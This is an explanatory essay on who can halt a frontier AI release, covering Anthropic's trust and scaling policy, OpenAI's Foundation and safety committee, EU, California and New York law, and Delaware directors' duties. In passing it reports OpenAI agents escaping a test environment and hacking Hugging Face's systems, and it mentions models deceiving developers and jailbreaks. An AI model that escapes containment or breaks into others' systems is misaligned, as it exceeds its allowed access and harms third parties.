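Somebody has to be able to correct a trust if its members turn out to be incompetent or elect directors who dismiss a good chief executive for bad reasons. Under the rules that Morley and colleagues described in 2023, most changes to the trust were supposed to go through the trustees and either the board or the shareholders. As a failsafe, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as the trust gained power.

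The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that outsiders could not check the details. Anthropic addressed the secrecy complaint in October 2026 by filing the trust agreement with its prospectus.

The filing doesn't fully resolve the other complaint. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Outside investors can't do this by themselves, so the trust is fairly safe from a hedge fund that wants faster releases, but less safe from founders and employees acting together.

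The founders and employees also own a lot of shares. If the trustees blocked Heron and the share price fell, these shareholders would have both the votes and a financial reason to overrule the decision. But they would also know more about the danger than most shareholders. Many of them joined because they cared about safety, and some would probably side with the trust. Stokel-Walker notes that any change to the structure needs substantial agreement among several parties, which would at least slow such a change.

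The trust agreement also limits who can go to court if the trustees ignore its terms. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' holding company can sue. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the votes of a defined group of shares for a year and keep them until the case ends. That group excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own.

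Very few investors could meet this condition. Even if the defined group made up only half of Anthropic's shares, a tenth of that group would have cost more than $60 billion at the first day's closing price. Amazon and Google are rich enough, but their Class N shares carry almost no votes, so they probably don't count. Anyone who first bought shares in November 2026 must wait until November 2027 to qualify.

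The high threshold protects the trustees from constant lawsuits by shareholders who want more profit. It also means that if the trustees became too timid or too friendly with management, management would be among those best placed to sue them. The public has no right to sue, although the trust exists partly for its benefit. In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it wasn't ready to present it as a model for others.

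### OpenAI's Foundation and its power to halt a release

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. Its stake of about 26% would not usually be enough to choose the board, but a special class of shares gives it the sole power to appoint directors. It can also remove them. Only the Foundation's own board can give up the special shares.

These terms come from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to restructure, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have objected. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The two states got OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge and made more specific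 demands about safety.

One of these requires the company's directors, on safety and security issues, to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's directors can weigh a $25 billion loss against the risk from Heron, but under OpenAI's rule they would have to ignore the loss.

A director could still bring money into the discussion indirectly, by arguing that revenue from Heron would pay for safety research or that the mission would suffer if a careless rival took the lead. The rule also applies only to safety and security issues, and OpenAI has not publicly explained which issues count. Still, the rule would make it harder for a director to defend a release by citing the quarterly forecast.

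The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The memorandum also provides for the committee to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, to be set out in a contract. The committee could stop Heron on the Friday before launch if it distrusted the tests, even if the model had passed them all, whereas Anthropic's trust has no comparable right.

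The committee was much weaker when OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024. Altman was a member, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the new arrangement gives it a "pretty active role".

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has already used some of its power, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who opposed the company's restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice. He said several other models were late because the committee had asked for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

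The delayed releases are better evidence of the committee's power than a right on paper. But if nobody objected to the delays, the committee has yet to overrule management. The campaigners also point out that the public doesn't know which models were delayed, when or why. The chief executive would accept a two-day delay to a minor product much more easily than a three-month delay to the company's most important model.

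### The people who oversee OpenAI

Kolter is a director of the Foundation but not of the company. He can attend the company's board and committee meetings as an observer, and he receives the same information as its directors. For almost a year after the restructuring, he was the only Foundation director without a vote on the company's board.

The nonprofit law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors who joined both boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. Directors whose companies are waiting for a new model might be less willing to delay it.

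The memorandum required the OpenAI Foundation to appoint, within a year, a second director who served only on its board. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano. He joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano had led research at OpenAI on making AI systems follow human intentions, and later became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He advises a US government centre that tests AI models, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

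Christiano's arrival makes the committee better at judging technical evidence and a little more independent. It doesn't change the majority on the Foundation's board, which appoints the company's directors and could presumably replace the committee's members too. The memorandum requires OpenAI to tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but not about a change of members.

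Sharing directors has some advantages. A director who sits on both boards hears about the company's plans early, while one who sits only on the Foundation's board might hear about Heron when the launch date is already public. Both boards are also supposed to put the mission first on safety, so in theory their duties don't conflict. Directors who serve on both must take yearly training on these duties, and the company's chief compliance officer is one of the trainers.

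The OpenAI Foundation has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. Not For Private Gain puts the value of its stake at close to $200 billion, so a 5% fall in the share price would leave it with about $10 billion less to give away. Its directors wouldn't lose that money personally, but they could honestly believe that the charity's work on curing diseases justified a slightly riskier release.

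A shortage of staff may be a more serious weakness. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company, though it had hired people to make grants. The safety committee consists of part-time directors. In the same lawsuit, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety, even though the Foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety.

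The committee could fix this without changing any rules. The company must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. Even three or four analysts with access to test logs could have noticed that somebody had shortened Heron's test. It would be better if the Foundation hired them itself, because staff on loan from the company might worry about how it would treat them when they went back.

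Without such help, the committee depends on management to tell it about problems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems, after earlier failures to contain them. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether the committee had known about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

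Outsiders have a better chance of enforcing these rules on OpenAI than of enforcing the rules of Anthropic's trust. California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to court in San Francisco without owning shares. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, meaning all of humanity. Neither is likely to intervene within a couple of days, but both can demand explanations afterwards.

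They will also have a say if OpenAI goes public. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any amendment that materially reduces its special shareholder rights. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the committee's contract would remain in force after a listing.

### Companies that a founder or parent controls

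Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known to have an outside trust or foundation above their management. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so a dispute its own leaders couldn't settle would go to Alphabet's executives and then to its board. Alphabet's two founders hold most of the shareholder votes. Meta has an Oversight Board, but it rules on posts and accounts, not on the release of AI models.

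The directors of Meta and xAI could vote to hold back a dangerous model, and the business judgment rule would protect them if shareholders sued. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls most of its shareholder votes, and Elon Musk has similar control over xAI. A director who stopped a release that either of them wanted would need that person's support to be re-elected.

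## Promises to pause, and who may rewrite them

A company can stop a release more easily if it has already promised in writing to stop in those circumstances. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. It could do so because the people the promise was meant to restrain could also rewrite it.

### How a written rule helps a safety officer

Suppose Heron's company had a rule against releasing any model if testers got past its biological weapons safeguard in more than 1 of 40 attempts, and by the Friday before the launch they had succeeded 3 times. Without the rule, the head of safety would have to persuade the chief executive that the danger justified a three-week delay, while the head of product could cite a revenue forecast. With the rule, the head of safety would only have to show that the result exceeded the limit. The chief executive could still dispute the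 test or ask the board to change the rule, but either would take time and leave a record.

The company can also write the rule at a calmer moment. A year before the launch, nobody knows whose product it will delay.

Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy strengthened the company's safety officer in roughly this way. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic to work on its own. The policy required strong protection against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) when users asked about chemical and biological weapons. Researchers had to build filters, engineers had to run them in the company's products, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked.

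These people had different bosses and priorities. The Responsible Scaling Officer met them regularly and could point to a goal the company had published. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have achieved this level of protection without something like the policy, though he isn't sure it was worth all the effort. He worked on the policy himself, and in his example the rule led Anthropic to build safeguards but didn't stop a release.

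### What Anthropic promised until 2026

GovAI quotes Anthropic's earlier description of its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped the safeguards required at each threshold into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy or even store a model if it was far enough below the next threshold or already had the stronger safeguards.

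The promise always had an exception. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate. Heron's head of product could hardly have used the 2023 exception but might have used the 2024 one.

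Anthropic also changed some requirements around the time it had to meet them. In May 2025, the same month it put its ASL-3 protections into effect, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the security standard, so it no longer had to protect its models against theft by its own most skilled employees. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, not from theft. Karnofsky adds that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both reasons may be sound, but if a company changes a target just before the deadline, outsiders will find it hard to tell a sensible correction from a missed target.

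Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise to pause. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic committed to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also recommended security strong enough to resist thieves working for a state, but would not commit to following that recommendation alone. GovAI stresses that no existing safeguard got weaker. But Anthropic used to start from demanding requirements and could lower them if rivals were careless, while it now starts from easier ones and raises them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

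In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so a safety officer has nothing to enforce. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That promise has no test that would trigger it, and nobody has the job of invoking it.

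### When Anthropic still has to wait

Anthropic kept three commitments that depend on its competitors, and two of them can require a delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
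| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" here refers only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. Even if Heron could help someone build a biological weapon, the first two commitments would not apply unless it could also transform research.

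Even for a highly capable model, neither commitment applies in a close race with one careless rival, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and not all of its competitors would be careful. This is also when a pause costs shareholders the most, because customers can easily switch. Karnofsky describes the commitments as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and doesn't expect them to do much good or harm as written. A company can rarely know how well its rivals protect their models, and he didn't want a promise that would force Anthropic into an expensive pause whenever it lacked that information.

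The first commitment may already apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model probably did not meet the threshold. The commitment covers models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so the statement to investors could trigger it, but only if there were also clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

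### Who can change the rules

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* describes essentially the same procedure in October 2024. The trustees can't veto a change. Since the policy names both people as proposers, an officer who opposed a change could perhaps block it by declining to propose it. But the chief executive could then presumably look for another officer, as with a release.

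The policy sets no waiting period. Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Suppose Heron's company had the same procedure. On Saturday, the chief executive and the safety officer could propose raising the limit from 1 successful attack in 40 to 4 in 40. On Sunday, the directors could phone the trustees and approve the change. On Tuesday, the company could publish the new rule and launch Heron without breaking it. The procedure would allow the launch, though the fear of bad publicity might well prevent it.

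Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and still listed the July version as current in early December. Some of the changes strengthened oversight, such as one in April that let the trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. A new kind of policy will contain mistakes, and a company that couldn't correct them might waste its safety staff's time on the wrong risks. But a company should not be able to weaken a rule the night before a launch, whereas there is rarely an urgent reason to block a stricter one. It could let stricter rules take effect at once and make weaker ones wait 90 days unless the trust agreed to them sooner.

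Changing a definition can matter as much as changing a promise. In July, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research, which normally requires AI progress to reach double its earlier pace. If progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI, and AI brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the pace. The revised definition doesn't count this, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic says the threshold should detect a runaway acceleration. That makes sense, but the revision also changes when the commitments about highly capable models apply.

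Someone still has to interpret a fixed definition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low in mid-July. But METR, which had access to extensive non-public data, thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by then.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

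Anthropic's official reason was that it faced a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all developers do, so one company's pause may not reduce it. If careful companies stopped and others carried on, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

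Karnofsky argues that the promise made it harder to judge the models honestly. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without stopping or drastically slowing development, possibly for years. Staff assessing a model therefore knew that finding it had crossed a threshold could be extremely damaging to their company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

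On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a lower threshold for automated research. Crossing it would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was getting harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage even though the threshold hadn't required it. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold.

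Karnofsky also describes a grey zone in which a company can neither show that a risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they guard against was high, despite running a large randomised trial. He expects that a company that paused in this zone would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

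The grey zone is a serious problem for any pause that is supposed to persuade governments. The pressure on staff came partly from the heavy consequences of finding that a model had crossed a threshold, and partly from Anthropic's own employees having to make that judgment. Anthropic reduced the consequences, but it could instead have let outsiders with access like METR's make the judgment. Karnofsky would probably still object, because he thinks an automatic pause would often be the wrong response even if the outsiders judged correctly.

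### Did the promise ever bind anyone?

Critics argue that a company hasn't committed itself if it can drop a promise once keeping it becomes expensive. The post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also raises the question of how far Anthropic benefited from people who had acted on its promises. Someone might have taken a job there because they believed the company would stop if its models became too dangerous. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but he accepts that the company was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise.

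GovAI's first reaction to the change was rather negative. Under the old promise, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have done more harm to Anthropic's reputation, and GovAI doubts that a risk report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause the same outcry. However, GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely, and if Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the exception, the company would have had a reason to play down the risk its models added. GovAI concludes that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about the limits than to retain a promise it wouldn't follow.

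The critics are right about the most demanding part of the promise, since Anthropic removed it before it could force a long pause. But the jailbreak protections suggest that people did follow the rule when doing so took staff time and annoyed some customers. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept the rest. Karnofsky himself didn't believe that such a policy would make any frontier company pause for long on its own.

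Anthropic announced a six-week delay to a model in November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Management can evidently choose to wait without the old promise, but the safety officer no longer has a published rule to cite if management would rather not wait.

Karnofsky also predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest once the consequences were less severe. Anthropic's statement in November that it had met the research threshold fits this prediction. But METR's view suggests that Anthropic could have said so months earlier. A company preparing to sell shares also has other reasons to be candid with investors.

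Karnofsky, who worked on safety and had advised the Responsible Scaling Officer, spent about a year arguing to drop the promise and then led the rewrite. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he has a financial interest in the company's success. His reasons still deserve an answer, but a company can't assume that its safety staff will always defend the strictest rule.

### When a rival is careless

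OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a kind of risk if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities of that kind without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

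Suppose Heron's safeguards stop 95% of attacks and the rival's stop 50%. Under a rule like OpenAI's, Heron's company might argue that 60% was now enough because criminals would use the rival's model anyway. It would still be more careful than its rival, but it would have lowered its standard because of the rival's weaker one. The requirement to announce the change is valuable because customers, regulators and the company's own staff could then object.

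Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was looser. In it, the company presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. That gave a safety officer little to rely on, since there would nearly always be some developer that hadn't. Google DeepMind has since updated its framework, and OpenAI was rewriting its rules in August 2026, so either clause may have changed.

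### Who decides that marginal risk played a "major role"

All these clauses rely on the marginal risk argument, which can justify almost any release. Heron's company might launch because its rival is about to, and the rival might then cite that launch to justify its own. Each could say it had added little to the danger, although together they had created all of it. The argument also depends on information about the rival's safeguards, which outsiders can rarely check.

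If Anthropic finds that industry-wide AI risk is high and relies even partly on the marginal risk argument to go ahead, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors'. The report must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits the company expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The report needs approval from the board and from the trustees, who have no money at stake, only if the argument plays a "major role".

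There is a wide range between "partly" and "major", and the policy doesn't name anyone to decide where a report falls. The Responsible Scaling Officer presumably decides, as the policy's interpreter. A simple test would be whether the company would still release the model if the rival didn't exist. The head of product at Heron's company would have to answer no on that Friday.

Anthropic already has a better procedure for judging whether a public risk report omits too much. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each decide that it does. The company could likewise let any of the four decide that marginal risk played a major role, provided the trustees saw the report before management approved it.

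## What the law requires, and what it may forbid

No law in force in the European Union, California or Delaware gives a safety officer a veto over a release, and neither does the New York law that takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers have mostly required AI companies to publish safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents, but have let each company choose who decides on a release. These laws can still help a safety officer, because a chief executive who ignores the company's published rules may now be breaking the law.

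### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm to society) from their most advanced general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

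The chapter's eighth commitment assigns responsibility for systemic risk and closely follows the three lines of defense. A board committee or an independent body oversees the company's risk management. The executives who run research and products own the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the process works.

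The executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development, so Heron's head of product couldn't also be the monitor. But the monitor may report to the chief executive, and the Code doesn't give the monitor a right to refuse a launch.

Signatories must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because Heron's full biological weapons test takes nine days, and a safety team that has to wait for chips can't finish it before the launch. The Code is vaguer about independence. It expects pay and other incentives to discourage excessive risk-taking and staff to be able to challenge decisions, but it doesn't bar risk staff from owning shares.

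Another commitment comes closer to blocking a release. Signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are too high, signatories must take appropriate measures, such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it. Heron's company would have to explain to the EU's AI Office why it considered the risk acceptable. However, the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and management applies them.

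Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can request information, demand access to a model and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Heron's company had sales of $60 billion a year, the largest fine would be $1.8 billion, well below the $25 billion that a pause might cost its shareholders. But a recall could cost far more than the fine.

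The Commission's power is weaker before release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Signatories have promised to manage risks at those stages too, but a company could argue that the Commission can't punish it for what happened in a training run.

### California's SB 53

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), passed in September, was the first American law of this kind. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework that describes how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework must also describe the company's "internal governance practices", but the law doesn't specify what they should be, so a company could give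 its head of safety a veto or let the chief executive decide alone.

The law's most important rule for a safety officer is that a company must comply with its own framework. Suppose Heron's company has put its limit of 1 successful attack in 40 into its framework. Testers get past the biological weapons safeguard in 3 of 40 attempts, and the chief executive launches anyway. The company has then broken California law. It would also break the law if the framework required the head of safety's signature and the chief executive launched without it.

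The penalty is small, though. It can't exceed $1 million per violation, or 1/25,000 of what the pause would cost shareholders, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could apparently weaken the limit on Sunday, launch on Tuesday and justify the change the following month, although leaving the old rule on its website in the meantime might count as misleading the public.

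SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This could cover statements about the shortened test of Heron's own capabilities, which is separate from the attacks on its safeguard. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. If the summary reported that Heron had solved 3 of the 50 planning tasks but omitted that the research lead had cut the number of tries per task from ten to one, the attorney general would have a plausible case.

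Internal use gets less scrutiny. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential, and the law gives the office no power to stop the company from using the model.

Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. It covers, for example, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises that risk. The law didn't cover an OpenAI agent's hack of the AI company Hugging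 Face in July 2026, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake. In August, OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Outsiders have already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had complained about the release of a coding model, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments, including some on loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

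California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the hacking. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) adds that the suit also names the OpenAI Foundation, whose safety committee can halt releases. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. If Bonta wins, public nuisance law, which is much older than SB 53, could restrict how OpenAI develops models in a way that SB 53's fines can't.

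### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version the following March. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework that includes details of their internal governance, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

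New York also has more room to tighten its rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the state Department of Financial Services' broad powers to write and enforce regulations. The department has long supervised banks, so it knows what a chief risk officer should do. It could ask companies for much more detail about who approves a release, though nothing suggests it plans to require a veto.

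| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | The company chooses, but the Code separates the monitoring of risk from research and products | The company chooses and must follow its own framework | The company chooses and must describe its governance |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
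| Who enforces the rules | The European Commission | The attorney general | The attorney general and the Department of Financial Services |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois has passed a similar law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach because companies hold most of the expertise and governments still need evidence about what works. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check their claims. That is reasonable for a new technology, but the checks have to be good. An official who sees only the published summary of Heron's test would overlook the missing tries as easily as the board.

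### Protecting the person who objects

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the authority to investigate, but not to journalists.

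The engineer who ran Heron's shortened test would probably qualify. The engineer could use an anonymous channel, which large developers must provide, and would get monthly updates on the investigation. The company would have to share the report at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except those accused in it. Anthropic's own policy has no such exclusion for the chief executive.

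If the company fires the engineer, the engineer has to show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to meet the high standard of clear and convincing evidence to prove that it would have fired the engineer anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and this relief stays in force during an appeal.

Many people who might notice a danger don't count as covered employees. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this to late amendments that narrowed eligibility. A salesperson who hears that the test was a sham, or a programmer who works on Heron's payment system, has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct, but not those who report a danger that breaks no rule.

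The general law also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. This may be the closest thing to a legal right to say no. If launching Heron would violate the company's framework, and therefore SB 53, a head of safety could refuse to sign and sue if the chief executive retaliated. New York's general whistleblower law goes further by covering former employees and contractors, and by protecting people who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it is legal.

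These laws protect the career of a head of safety who refuses to sign, but they don't stop the launch. The chief executive can leave that person in the job and ask somebody else to sign.

### A state power to shut models down

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to plan tougher rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) notes that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a "kill switch". Four outside experts advised on the recommendations: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

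Under recommendations released on November 18, California would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and it could cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

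Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. That makes it a last resort, and it probably wouldn't have delayed Heron, because on the Friday before the launch nothing had gone wrong yet and no state official knew about the 3 successful attacks.

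Independent testing might do more for Heron, since an outside tester could notice if somebody had shortened the test. But Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The panel would license auditors and have the state consider assigning them, so companies couldn't pick the friendliest. It would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

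No bill had followed by early December, because legislators couldn't introduce new ones until they returned to Sacramento on December 7. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". Lawmakers will have to decide who can order a shutdown, what evidence that person needs and how a company can appeal. Shutting down a model that hospitals and banks depend on could itself do serious harm.

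### What Delaware expects of directors

Delaware's business judgment rule protects directors who make an informed decision, even a bad one. It gives much less protection to directors who never tried to find out about a danger. All directors have a duty of oversight, which Delaware's courts set out in the 1996 *Caremark* case. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors made no good-faith effort to create a system for hearing about serious problems, or if they knowingly ignored its warnings. The judge in *Caremark* called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

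In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker that had sold products contaminated with listeria. Three people died. Managers had received warnings for years, but the board had no committee on food safety, no regular discussion of it and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. Blue Bell argued that it had followed health regulations and that managers had updated the board on operations. The court reasoned that food safety was critical to an ice cream company, so its directors had to make a real effort to monitor it themselves.

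The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, rarely discussed safety, and treated the first crash mainly as a threat to the company's reputation. The court allowed the main claims against the directors to continue, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

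The *McDonald's* decision of January 2023 extended the duty to officers. Shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information about the areas they run and must pass serious warnings upwards. In March, it dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem, even if imperfectly.

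No Delaware court appears to have applied these cases to a frontier AI company, but a judge would probably consider preventing catastrophe as central to Heron's company as clean equipment was to Blue Bell. The directors should therefore have a committee that discusses model safety regularly and a rule that dangerous test results must be reported to it. Under *McDonald's*, a head of safety who is an officer would have a duty to report the failed safeguard, and a chief executive who hid the failure from the board could be personally liable.

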